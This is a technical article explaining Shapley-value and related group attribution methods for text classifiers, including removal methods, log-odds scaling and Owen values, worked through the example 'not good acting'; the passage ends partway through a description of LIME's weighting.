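# Scoring groups of words in text classifiers, and whether the scores match the model's behaviour

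## Text classifiers, word scores and the Shapley value

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Most classifiers in current use are neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and inspecting those parameters does not reveal why a particular review was classified as negative. One family of explanation methods therefore runs the classifier on many versions of the same text, each with some words missing, and uses only the outputs to divide the credit for the prediction among words or groups of words. These methods produce scores for almost any text, but how well the scores match the classifier's behaviour is much less settled, especially for phrases such as "not good", where the words act together.

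### What a fine-tuned classifier outputs

Developers usually build a text classifier in two stages. They first train a general language model on a large body of unlabelled text, then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of a single task. For example, *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model with 110 million parameters, on 53,879 examples from SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative.

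The fine-tuned network computes one raw number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With two classes, the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of "positive". Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 2 means about 88%, and −4 means about 2%. Log-odds are useful because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. For example, a rise from 98% to 99.8% moves the log-odds from 3.9 to 6.2.

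BERT dates from 2018, but it and its relatives are still common test subjects. Newer classifiers are larger and start from newer language models, but their output has the same form. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits five classifiers with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from the language model Qwen3.5. Each returns a probability for every option in a single pass, without writing any prose, and an explanation has to account for such a probability. For example, given a note about a man with sudden chest pressure and very low blood pressure, one classifier returned 0.896 for "immediate" care, 0.061 for "urgent" and 0.043 for "non-urgent".

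### Scores for single words

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, that expresses how much each part contributed to one particular output. For text the parts are usually words. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the most common kind an exact form:

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the word's score, and φ₀ is a starting value for the text with no words. The right-hand side is a linear model that approximates the network on this one text. It has no term for two words together, so any joint effect has to be included in the scores of single words.

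That causes trouble with ordinary phrases. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, discuss the negative review "a waste of good performance". LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered versions of a text, picks out "waste" as the key word. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the role of "good" in a negative prediction. When Chen and colleagues scored phrases as well as words, the most important piece of the text was "waste of good", in which the negative word overrides the positive one.

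Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, found the problem in LSTMs, which predate BERT and process text one word at a time. In the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" is strongly positive by itself, with a weight in the 93rd percentile in a simple linear classifier. The methods they compared with their own still scored it as neutral or highly negative, because the negativity of the whole phrase affected the word's score. Similar cases occur in recent decoder-only language models, the type behind most chatbots. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of a review that is negative because of the words "very little positive". Several attribution methods highlight "positive" or its neighbours and miss the phrase.

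Such scores can mislead without being wrong. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for which word-by-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Masking "never" turns the classifier's output from positive to negative, so the word's positive score fairly reflects the effect of removing it. But the score misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the classifier treats "never" as praise. The word has its effect only in combination with "fails", and a single score for "never" can't show that condition.

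### Words as players in a game

Researchers use cooperative game theory to measure precisely what a word contributes when it appears with different sets of other words. This branch of mathematics studies how groups produce a joint gain and how their members might divide it. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives a value to every subset of them, called a coalition. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes how this framework fits many machine-learning problems, with input features, training examples or whole models as the players.

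For a text classifier the players are the words of one input, and v(S) is the classifier's output for one class when only the words in S are present. One game in *SVARM-IQ* (2024) has exactly this form. The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews from the IMDB website, and the value of a coalition is the sentiment rating, from −1 to 1, of the text with all other words deleted. The game in shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for a software package, differs in two details: a mask token takes the place of each absent word, and the scores shift so that the empty text has value 0. (Notation varies. Kang and colleagues use S for the words they mask, not for the words they keep.)

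The three-word text "not good acting" is enough to show the arithmetic. The values below are invented log-odds for the class "positive" on this text.

| Words present | v(S), log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| not | −1 | 27% |
| good | 2 | 88% |
| acting | 0 | 50% |
| not good | −2 | 12% |
| not acting | −1 | 27% |
| good acting | 3 | 95% |
| not good acting | −4 | 2% |

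The simplest way to score a word from this table is leave-one-out, which removes the word from the full text and records the change in output. Without "not" the output is 3, so "not" scores −4 − 3 = −7. Similarly, "good" scores −4 − (−1) = −3 and "acting" scores −4 − (−2) = −2. The three scores add up to −12, but the full text only changes the output from 0 to −4. Delaunay points out that leave-one-out can also understate a word's effect. If either of two clinical warning signs in a text is enough for an "immediate" decision, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

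### The Shapley value

Both faults come from examining each word in only one context, the text with every other word present. The Shapley value averages over all contexts. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. He was concerned that game theory assumed players could value every prospect before them, yet had no general way to value the prospect of playing a game. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described a player's value as his "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

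The coalition forms in the following way. The players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each receives the change in v that occurs on arrival. The Shapley value is a player's average change over all possible orders. Three words have six orders:

| Order of arrival | not | good | acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, acting | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| not, acting, good | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
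| good, not, acting | −4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| good, acting, not | −7 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| acting, not, good | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| acting, good, not | −7 | 3 | 0 | −4 |
| Sum | −21 | 0 | −3 | −24 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −3.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −4 |

In the fourth row, adding "good" first moves the output from 0 to 2. Adding "acting" next moves it to 3, and adding "not" last moves it to −4, a change of −7.

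Writing out every order is wasteful, because the change that a word makes depends only on which words came before it and not on their sequence. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula, in which n is the number of words and the sum runs over every set S that lacks word i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words of S come before i. The words before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and the words after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! orders in total. For "not", the empty set has a share of 1/3, "good" alone 1/6, "acting" alone 1/6, and "good acting" 1/3. The score is therefore (1/3)(−1) + (1/6)(−4) + (1/6)(−1) + (1/3)(−7) = −3.5, as in the table.

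### Why these weights

Other weights are possible. The Banzhaf value, one of several alternatives that Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, set beside Shapley's, counts every set S equally. In the example it gives −3.25 to "not", 0.25 to "good" and −0.25 to "acting", which makes −3.25 in total and not −4. The case for Shapley's weights rests on a theorem: they are the only ones that satisfy a short list of conditions, or axioms. Rozemberczki and colleagues list four, which for words come to this:

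- Efficiency: the scores of all the words add up to the value of the full text, measured from the value of the empty text.
- Symmetry: two words that make the same change to every coalition lacking both of them receive the same score.
- Null player: a word that never changes the output scores zero.
- Linearity: if the output is the sum of two classifiers' outputs, each word's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

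Shapley needed only three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covers null players. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* states it, the axiom applies to any coalition T that contains every player who makes a difference, and it requires the scores within T to add up to v(T). Adding a player who makes no difference to T leaves v(T) unchanged, so the total of the scores cannot change and the added player's score must be zero.

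Lundberg and Lee made the theorem central to machine-learning practice in 2017 with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They showed that six existing attribution methods, including LIME, share the linear form above, and that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions on it. The scores must add up to the actual output. Absent features must score zero. If a model changes so that a word's contribution rises or stays the same in every context, the word's score must not fall. In the example, leave-one-out breaks the first condition because its scores total −12.

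The theorem determines how to divide v among single words once v is fixed, but not whether v is a sensible description of the classifier. A different method of removing words gives a different v, and so a different set of uniquely correct scores.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 8 for three words and more than a million for twenty. Evaluating all of them is impractical for texts of ordinary length, so the published figures are estimates. They come from a sample of orders or from KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, which fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions. The BERT experiments in *Empirical Characterization* used 100 evaluations per text. Delaunay used up to 512 evaluations, which took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds per input.

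### What should "not good" score?

In the example, "good" has a Shapley value of 0, the score of a word that does nothing. But adding "good" changes the output in every context. It raises the output by 2 for the empty text and by 3 for "acting", and lowers it by 1 for "not" and by 3 for "not acting". These changes cancel in the weighted average that gives the Shapley value. As Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) write in *SHAP-IQ*, the Shapley value gives no information about interactions between features. A second classifier in which "not" contributed −3.5, "good" 0 and "acting" −0.5, whatever the other words, would have the same Shapley values. But for "good acting" it would output −0.5, a 38% chance of "positive", while the first classifier outputs 3, or 95%.

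The phrase "not good" can also be scored as a unit, and the table allows more than one score. The two word scores add up to −3.5, the phrase by itself has a value of −2, and adding the phrase to "acting" moves the output from 0 to −4. All three numbers are calculated correctly. Naudot and colleagues warn that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually, and that anyone scoring a group has to decide which to measure.

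Intuition is a poor guide to that decision, because an explanation can look right to people without reflecting what the model does, and vice versa. The first quality is called plausibility and the second faithfulness. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits this distinction to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, and argues that it matters in law because an unfaithful explanation can make a biased decision look principled.

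Most people would expect any decent classifier to reverse its prediction when "good" becomes "not good", so an explanation that shows "not" cancelling "good" would look right to them even if the classifier did not work that way. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) used about 200 short reviews to test a DistilBERT classifier fine-tuned on SST-2. The predicted label never changed when they replaced words with synonyms, but it flipped in only 28.5% of cases when they inserted a negation. The sample is small, and the templates that inserted the negations may have caused some of the failures, since adding "not" mechanically does not always reverse a sentence's meaning. Even so, an explanation that showed "not" cancelling "good" would probably misdescribe the classifier for many of these reviews.

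## What the model's output means when words are missing

In the table for "not good acting", every set of words had a value. A real classifier produces outputs for texts, not for sets of words, so v(S) is undefined until someone chooses a removal method and an output scale. The removal method determines what the classifier reads in place of a missing word, such as "not". The output scale can be probability or log-odds. Either choice can change every score in the text.

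### Removal methods

The table shows what happens to "not good acting" under four common methods when "not" is missing.

| Removal method | What the classifier reads | What the effect of "not" is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "good acting" | A shorter text without the word |
| Mask or padding token | A placeholder, then "good acting" | A slot with hidden content |
| Random replacement | "Tuesday good acting" | An unrelated word |
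| Language-model replacement | "very good acting", "some good acting" and so on | The words that usually stand there |

Some researchers replace a missing word with the mask token used to pre-train BERT-like models, and others use a padding token, a token for unknown words or a vector of zeros. A related method leaves the word in the text but sets its attention mask to zero, so that no other position can attend to it.

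Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, worked out the language-model version. BERT, in its original role of guessing hidden words, gives each candidate word w a probability of standing in the gap. The output without word i is then an average over the candidates:

p(class | text without word i) = Σ P(w | rest of the text) × p(class | text with w in place of word i)

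For example, the classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look like evidence for "positive". Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" would give 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the weighted average.

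BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, and with two missing words the sum is over pairs of entries, so the full average takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 10⁻⁵. Harbecke and Alt instead sampled likely replacements in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020).

Kim and colleagues found that words with a neutral sentiment label had an average score of 0.053 with their method and 0.175 with padding tokens. The lower score looks right to people, but it is faithful only if the classifier ignores neutral words. In a second test, they replaced the top-scored words with samples from BERT and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. Their method did slightly better than the two placeholders (0.497 against 0.517 and 0.528, where lower is better), but the test used the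 same kind of replacement as the method, which probably helped it.

### Removing "not" from "not good"

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) cautions that the text left after a removal may no longer be meaningful input to the model. Deleting "not" from "not good acting" causes a different problem, because the remaining "good acting" makes sense but means the opposite. The leave-one-out score of −7 therefore compares a complaint with a compliment. It correctly measures what would happen if the writer had left the word out, but it is a poor measure of how much the classifier gains from having the word, because "good acting" doesn't leave open whether the acting was good.

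A mask token leaves open what the missing word was, at least in principle. A sensible reader of "___ good acting" would allow for both "very" and "not", but whether a given network does so depends on its training. Substituting a random word is likely to give a result close to deletion, since "good" is still the only word with a clear sentiment, but it produces a text that nobody would write.

Replacing the missing word with a language model's guesses makes the uncertainty explicit. Suppose the language model fills the gap with "very" half the time, "really" 30% of the time and "not" 20% of the time, and the classifier gives the three texts a 96%, 95% and 2% chance of being positive. The weighted average is 77%, or log-odds of 1.2. The text with "not" has log-odds of about −4, so the score for "not" is −4 − 1.2 = −5.2 instead of −7.

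The score has shrunk because the original word is one of its own replacements. This kind of score therefore depends on how predictable a word is as well as on how much it affects the output. In "___ good at all", a language model would give "not" a probability close to 1. The average output would then hardly differ from the original, and "not" would score close to zero, however heavily the classifier relied on it.

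### The out-of-distribution objection

A reviewer might well write "good acting", but most removals leave something much stranger. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, developed the worry about such texts into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Scores based on removal depend on the classifier's outputs for altered texts.
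2. Those texts are out-of-distribution, meaning that they do not come from the distribution of texts used in training.
3. The training data therefore do little to determine the outputs. Accidents such as the random initial parameters and the order of the training examples have more influence, as do the developer's settings.
4. People take a word's score to show what the classifier has learned to treat as evidence.
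5. The scores therefore convey something different from what people take them to convey.

Their example is a BERT classifier fine-tuned on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking a word leaves only a mask token, so every score depends on the model's output for an input that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. A different random seed could change that output, and therefore every score, even if the model had learned exactly the same things about the words.

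Hase and colleagues distinguish their objection from an earlier one by Sara Hooker and colleagues, that nobody can tell whether accuracy falls because information is missing or because the input is unusual. Hase and colleagues see no ambiguity for a single trained model, since replacing the words caused the change in output. The score measures that change accurately, but they doubt whether it reveals anything about how the model handles ordinary text.

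The objection depends mostly on its third step, which can hold to varying degrees. A network might respond to a mask token much as it does to an uninformative word, and if so, the objection is weak. Only experiments can settle this, and the answer may differ between types of model.

### Encoders and decoders

Masked encoders such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words, so the mask token is part of their pretraining. Kim and colleagues still left it out of their comparison because it never appears during fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded the accuracy, taking a smaller drop as a sign that the altered text was more like the model's training data.

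The mask token and the attention mask did best. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens, and for RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask. Language-model replacement was often more than 10 points behind the best method, but the comparison favoured the other methods, which used a majority vote over ten random removals per text. Language-model replacement used only one because it was so slow. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here. If "very" replaces "not" in "not good", a classifier that switches to "positive" has handled the new text correctly, but the test counts an error.

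Causal decoders, which predict each word from the words before it, usually have no mask token in pre-training, so a placeholder is an unfamiliar string to them. In one comparison on the Qwen3.5-based classifiers that Delaunay audited, replacing the top-scored words with placeholders instead of deleting them lowered comprehensiveness from 0.664 to 0.598. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability when those words are removed.

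Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested whether altered texts were out-of-distribution for Gemma-2b, a small Google decoder. They compared a version fine-tuned for the task with one trained only to follow instructions. An altered text counted as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than it gave 99% of 200 original sentences. The table gives the share of altered SST-2 texts that were out-of-distribution, as a range over three attribution methods.

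| What replaces the top-scored words | Fine-tuned for the task | Instruction-tuned only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention mask set to zero | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Words written by an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The low percentages after fine-tuning don't establish that the problem has gone away. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text. If so, the percentages are low because the model's likelihoods no longer separate odd text from normal text, and its class outputs on odd text may still be meaningless. More encouragingly, when they ranked attribution methods by faithfulness, the rankings for the fine-tuned model agreed well across removal methods, while for the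 instruction-tuned model only the rankings based on editor models agreed.

Replacement words from an encoder can also help explain a decoder. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, repeatedly replaced a random 30% of a prompt's tokens with RoBERTa's predictions and recorded how the probability of the next word changed. Across six decoders, the resulting scores were more faithful than those from seven other methods, but the task was text generation, not classification.

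The evidence best supports using the mask token or attention mask to remove words from the input of an encoder with ordinary fine-tuning. Deletion or fluent replacement is safer for a decoder.

### Training on texts with gaps

Developers can also train the model on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

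Retraining with missing words also changed the explanations. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues used random search to look for the words whose removal most reduced the predicted class's probability. Removing them lowered the probability by an average of 55.8 points in standard models and 31.6 points in retrained ones. They conclude that odd inputs make it easier to push the output towards 0 or 1. The retrained models may also have learned to depend less on any few words, which could explain part of the difference.

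Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the method to every degree of masking. They masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in half of each batch and left the other half complete. They tried this with two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on complete texts. Training needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks.

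To check the result, they compared the network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. The test texts consistently looked in-distribution only after masked fine-tuning. This kind of statistical test can't prove that texts are in-distribution, but it can detect when they aren't, as it did for ordinary fine-tuning.

In their experiments, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class when mask tokens replaced the whole text. This matters for Shapley values because a fully masked text is the empty coalition, and the model's output on it is the starting value φ₀. If φ₀ is an accident of training, so is the total that the Shapley values divide among the words. Masked fine-tuning raised performance on these texts to the level of the simple rule.

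Training on texts with gaps also makes v(S) an estimate of how likely the class is, given only the words in S. During training, "___ good acting" is sometimes labelled "negative" and sometimes "positive", and the model can't recover the hidden word. It does best in training by outputting the share of such texts that are positive. v(S) therefore reflects the data as well as the classifier. If bad reviews mention acting more often than good ones, "acting" can receive a negative score even if the classifier ignores it when given the full text.

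The main limitation is that retraining produces a different model, as Hase and colleagues point out. That works for a developer willing to deploy the retrained classifier, as Madsen and colleagues intend, but not for an auditor who has to explain an existing one. Masked fine-tuning also builds on an encoder's prior training with mask tokens, and Madsen and colleagues leave extending it to causal decoders for future work.

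Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that needs less computation and leaves the original model unchanged. They define missingness bias as the difference between how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with parts missing. To reduce it, they add a small layer that turns the logits z into Wz + b, and fit W and b so that the output for an altered input matches the prediction for the intact one. This reduced the bias on several kinds of medical data, including exam questions given to Llama-3.1-8B with a made-up string in place of the missing words.

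However, their main test of whether explanations improved used brain scans, not text. Also, with two classes, the ranking of the words in log-odds doesn't change if the layer only shifts the log-odds and multiplies them by a positive factor. The shift cancels out of every difference v(S with i) − v(S), and the factor multiplies every word's Shapley value by the same number.

### Natural rewrites as a test

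Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh changed how the texts are altered instead of changing the model. They fine-tuned three decoders with 1.4 to 6 billion parameters as editors. Each training example was a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, followed by its label and the complete text, so the editors learned to fill gaps to suit a given label.

One test of an attribution method masks the top-scored 10% of a text's tokens and has an editor model fill them in to suit a different label. If the classifier's prediction doesn't flip, the test masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A method that has found the words the classifier relies on should need fewer changes. For fine-tuned Gemma on SST-2 with the smallest editor, scores based on gradient size needed changes to 33.5% of the tokens on average, and leave-one-out needed 35.5%. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, needed 44.1%, hardly better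 than the 44.6% for a random order.

This is a bad result for KernelSHAP, but the test measures something slightly different from a word's contribution. Scores do well on it if they identify places where new words can change the prediction. Rewriting "good acting" as "good riddance" may well flip a classifier to "negative", even if "acting" had nothing to do with the original "positive". These editors are useful for testing scores but unsuitable for computing v(S), because they choose replacements to push the prediction towards a particular class, and a missing word should not favour any class.

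### Probability or log-odds

The choice of scale matters most when the classifier is confident. Delaunay describes a medical note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one of them might lower the log-odds of "immediate" care from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability would fall by only 0.046, from 0.989 to 0.943. Starting from log-odds of 1, the same loss of 1.7 would lower the probability by 0.40, from 0.73 to 0.33. Because of this flattening near 0 and 1, called saturation, a word's score in probability depends heavily on how much other evidence the text contains.

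Suppose two words each add 4 to log-odds that start at 0. Either word alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.982, and the two together raise it to 0.9997. Leave-one-out therefore gives each word a score of 4 in log-odds but only 0.018 in probability. Each word's Shapley value in probability is higher, about 0.25, because it also counts the context in which the other word is absent. But the pair still looks redundant in probability, because the second word adds almost nothing to the first, while in log-odds the two contributions simply add up.

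Log-odds only undo the flattening that comes from converting logits to probabilities. Leave-one-out still gives two words scores of zero when either word alone moves the log-odds as far as both together, because the redundancy is in the network's computation of the logits.

The log-odds scale has the opposite weakness, because it magnifies differences that hardly matter. A rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, a bigger change than losing a warning sign causes in Delaunay's example. At exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite, so Delaunay clips probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which limits the log-odds to about ±9.2. On one task where the classifier was only moderately confident, some altered texts came close to that limit, and scores computed from probabilities did somewhat better when the test also used probability.

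The scale also affects language-model replacement, because the result depends on whether the probabilities are averaged before or after they are converted to log-odds. In the "not good acting" example, averaging the three probabilities first gives log-odds of 1.2, while converting them first gives an average of 1.7. Kim and colleagues average first and use base-2 logarithms, which makes their scores 1.44 times as large as they would be with natural logarithms.

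Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence a word supplies, particularly when several words support the same class. Probability is better for judging practical consequences, such as whether removing a phrase would take a medical note below the threshold for an alert.

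## Ways to score a phrase that has already been chosen

The removal method and output scale determine the value of every set of words, but not how to score a phrase. In "not good acting", the phrase "not good" has already received scores of −2, −4 and −3.5, and the same table of values allows a fourth, −3. The calculations assume that a person or an algorithm has already chosen the phrase.

### Four scores for "not good"

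The phrase-alone score, −2, compares the phrase by itself with the empty text. The removal score, −4, applies leave-one-out to the phrase by removing both words from the full text at once. The summed score, −3.5, adds the two words' individual Shapley values.

The fourth score is the Shapley value of the phrase as one player in a smaller game whose only players are "not good" and "acting". Adding the phrase first moves the output from 0 to −2, and adding it after "acting" moves the output from 0 to −4, so its average contribution is −3. "Acting" contributes 0 when added first and −2 when added second, an average of −1.

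| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | −2 − 0 | −2 | What does the classifier make of the phrase with nothing around it? |
| Removal | −4 − 0 | −4 | How much does the output of this text depend on having the phrase? |
| One player | Average of −2 and −4 | −3 | How much does the phrase add on average, if phrases arrive whole and in random order? |
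| Summed | −3.5 + 0 | −3.5 | How much credit do the phrase's words get, if every word arrives separately? |

An editor needs the removal score to find out whether cutting a phrase would change the classification. A developer checking whether the classifier has learned that "not good" is negative may prefer the phrase-alone score, although a two-word text may be unlike anything in the training data.

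Removal scores and phrase-alone scores do not add up to the change in the model's output, which is −4 here. The removal scores of "not good" and "acting" are −4 and −2, which sum to −6, and their phrase-alone scores are −2 and 0, which sum to −2. The one-player scores (−3 and −1) and the summed scores (−3.5 and −0.5) both add up to −4.

With only two players, the one-player score is the average of the phrase-alone score and the removal score. In a text of five phrases, those two scores each get a fifth of the weight, and contexts with one, two or three other phrases present get the rest.

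In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) argue for treating each phrase as a single player rather than summing the Shapley values of its words. The single-player score is itself a Shapley value, so it satisfies the Shapley axioms with phrases as the players, and it needs far fewer evaluations. The two scores are guaranteed to agree only under strict conditions, mainly that the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each phrase.

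An advantage of the summed score is that, unlike one-player scores, it doesn't depend on how the rest of the text is grouped. For example, "not good acting" can also be divided naturally into two players, "not" and "good acting". "Good acting" then contributes 3 if it is added first and −3 if it is added second, so it scores 0, and "not" scores −4. "Not" therefore gets all of the credit under this grouping but shares it under the other. Naudot and colleagues warn that a new grouping creates a new game, and that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. Anyone comparing one-player scores between two classifiers therefore has to use the same phrases for both.

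Another method treats one phrase as a single player and each of the other words as a separate player. Jullum and colleagues trace this method to earlier work in game theory, where it helps to show which players gain by joining a group. In the example, it gives −3 again, because "acting" is the only other word. In a longer text, the score can differ from the one found by grouping every phrase, and the computation still grows exponentially with the number of separate words.

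### The Owen value

The Owen value shows how much of the credit belongs to each word in a phrase, which a one-player score doesn't, and its word scores always add up to the phrase's one-player score. According to Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013), in Guillermo Owen's 1977 scheme the groups first play a game among themselves, and the members of each group then share what their group has won. The Shapley value determines the payoffs at both levels.

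Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, give the formula, which for word i comes to this:

Ωᵢ = Σ Σ w(H) × w(S) × [ v(H with S and i) − v(H with S) ]

w(H) = |H|! × (k − |H| − 1)! / k!

w(S) = |S|! × (t − |S| − 1)! / t!

Here k is the number of groups and t is the number of words in i's own group. The first sum runs over every collection H of other groups, so each of those groups is either completely present or completely absent. |H| is the number of groups in H, not the number of words. The second sum runs over every set S of words from i's own group that doesn't include i.

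For the word "not", H is either empty or "acting", and S is either empty or "good". All the weights are 1/2, so each of the four contexts counts for a quarter:

(−1 − 4 − 1 − 7) / 4 = −3.25

The same calculation gives 0.25 for "good" and −1 for "acting". These are averages over the four orders of arrival in which "not" and "good" are adjacent. The ordinary Shapley values are averages over all six orders, including the two in which "acting" comes between "not" and "good".

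The two-step reading leads to the same numbers. The first step gives −3 to "not good" and −1 to "acting". The second step divides the −3 in a smaller Shapley game between "not" and "good", in which a word's value is the score the phrase would have had if it had contained only that word:

- With only "not", the phrase would add −1 whether or not "acting" was present, so its score would be −1.
- With only "good", it would add 2 to the empty text and 3 to "acting", so its score would be 2.5.
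- With both words, its score is −3.

If "not" is added first, it gets −1, and if it is added second, it gets −3 − 2.5 = −5.5, for an average of −3.25. "Good" gets 2.5 if it is added first and −2 if it is added second, for an average of 0.25.

The word "good" has a positive score of 0.25, but removing it from the full text would raise the log-odds from −4 to −1, so its presence there makes the prediction more negative. Naudot and colleagues point out that the sign of a Shapley or Owen value need not match the effect of removing a player from the full set, because the value also averages over other contexts.

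The Owen value also weakens the symmetry axiom. Suppose a review reads "dull, boring, tedious", and any one of the three words is enough to move the log-odds from 0 to −4. Each word has a Shapley value of about −1.33. Grouping "dull" with "boring" gives the pair and "tedious" Owen values of −2 each, and each word in the pair gets −1. "Tedious" then has twice the score of "dull", although the classifier treats them identically. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, make the related point for images that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how the groups are drawn.

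### Computing the scores

Grouping words into phrases saves a lot of computation. A text of 20 words has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of words, but if it consists of five phrases, it has only 2⁵ = 32 sets of phrases. At 5 milliseconds per evaluation, evaluating every subset of words would take 87 minutes, and evaluating every set of phrases would take 0.16 seconds. Jullum and colleagues calculate that putting 50 features into five groups reduces the computation by a factor of more than 10¹³.

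Owen values need more evaluations than one-player scores because they also use texts in which one phrase is partly present. With five phrases of four words each, there are 1,120 such texts, in addition to the 32 in which each phrase is either wholly present or wholly absent. So 1,152 evaluations are enough to score every phrase and every word within it exactly.

Longer texts with dozens of phrases still require estimates. KernelSHAP works on phrases just as it does on words, with one score per phrase. In its regression, a set with s of the M phrases present has the weight that Lundberg and Lee derived:

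weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of sets of s phrases that can be chosen from M phrases. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so the linear model has to match the classifier's output exactly on the empty text and the full text. With five phrases, a set of one or four has a weight of 0.2, and a set of two or three has a weight of 0.067.

In the example, the starting value must be 0, and the scores of "not good" and "acting" must add up to −4. The two remaining observations, −2 for "not good" alone and 0 for "acting" alone, have equal weights. The closest scores are −3 for "not good" and −1 for "acting". Each differs from its observation by 1, and both are the same as the one-player scores above.

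Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already used a similar regression in LIME. They stress that the units in an explanation need not be the model's own inputs. For images they used patches of similar pixels, and for text the units can be phrases. Standard LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so a version for phrases has to remove words by position. Otherwise, removing "not good" from a review would also remove "good" everywhere else it appears.

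Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the rest of the procedure. LIME chooses how many units to delete, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones at random. By default it creates 5,000 altered texts. The weight of each depends only on r, the share of units deleted:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − r))² / 2ν² )

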